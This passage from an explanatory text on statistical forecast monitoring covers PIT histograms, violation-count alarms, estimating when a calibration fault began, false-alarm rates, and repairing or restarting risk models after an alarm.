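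If the forecaster issues full distributions, the shape of the PIT histogram shows the type of fault. The histogram should cover only the recent period, because opposite errors can cancel out over the whole record, as they did for the wind forecasts at Schwerin. Grob and colleagues compare the distribution of PITs in a suspicious period with that of the preceding data. For the one-month US forecasts of their dynamic factor model, this comparison showed that the forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. The histogram for all years looked flat, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0.97.

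If forecasts are calibrated, a ten-bar histogram of 250 PITs has 25 in each bar on average, and bars of 16 or 34 can easily occur by chance. The data behind an alarm also overstate the fault, because the alarm comes when they look worst. A forecaster with a true violation rate of 7% triggers the counting rule only when the rate in the latest window reaches 9.6%, so a bank that adjusts its figures for a 9.6% rate will overcorrect.

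The user can estimate when the fault began by scoring each possible starting day. For a 5% figure and a suspected rate of 10%, each violation from that day up to the alarm adds log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 to the score, and every other day subtracts 0.054. The best estimate is the day with the highest score. This day is always a violation day, and sound forecasts produce only about one violation a month, so the estimate can easily be several weeks off.

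PITs allow better estimates of when the change began. After an alarm, Farran's monitor checks every possible starting day and picks the one after which the ranks look least uniform. In the simulations described earlier, this estimate was off by an average of 1.2 observations for abrupt changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. When the change expanded in three steps, the average error was 1,839 observations, because the method usually found the strongest step instead of the first.

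A single date can suggest too much precision. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) constructs a set of plausible dates instead. One version of the method simulates many histories with a change on each candidate date and keeps the date if the real data do not look extreme among them. The set contains the true date with a stated probability, provided that the alarm was not a false one raised before any change had occurred.

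The critical value doesn't give the probability that a particular alarm is false. Suppose 10 of 100 monitored forecasters are miscalibrated, the monitor detects 60% of them, and α is 5%. It will raise about six correct alarms and four or five false ones, so over 40% of alarms are false. The evidence from the data check and the histogram therefore matters, especially when miscalibrated forecasters are rare.

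Neither the detector nor the histogram identifies the cause. PITs that pile up near 1 could result from an outdated volatility estimate, a programming error or a new kind of trade that the model leaves out. An alarm from the counting rule also doesn't show the cost of the fault, because the rule doesn't take the size of the losses into account. To estimate the cost, the bank has to add up the losses beyond its forecasts and work out which decisions would have been different with better forecasts.

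### Repair and a new start

Grob and colleagues suggest re-estimating the model, changing its specification or replacing it after a sharp and lasting rise in the evidence. Re-estimation makes sense if the model has the right form and the market has changed. If the clustering part caused the alarm, new parameters may not be enough, because the model may have no way to adapt quickly.

The estimated starting date also helps to choose data for the new fit, but recent data are scarce. If a bank sets its 5% figure from the 100 days since the fault began, the true violation rate will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 days. Adding older data reduces this error but includes conditions from before the fault. The bank can give recent days more weight, or use a parametric model, which needs less data than a simple quantile.

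Farran suggests a milder correction, which reshapes the forecast distribution to match the PITs observed since the alarm and corrects more strongly when the evidence is stronger. The proposal remains untested.

An automatic repair can do more harm than the fault it is meant to fix. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, each alarm made the adapter discard part of what it had learned. In 60 of 450 runs in which the adapter received outcomes immediately, its error grew to more than 100 times that of a simple reference forecast. Without this reset, the error grew that much in one run. A person should therefore check a repair before it goes live, and the old model should stay available as a fallback.

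The new monitoring period needs an empty window, because the old one still contains the violations that caused the alarm, and they would make even a sound new model fail at once. But an empty 250-day window leaves the new model unmonitored for a year, when it has no track record. An e-process with a threshold of 100 can monitor the model during that year, since the bet on a 10% violation rate can reach the threshold after seven violations within eleven days.
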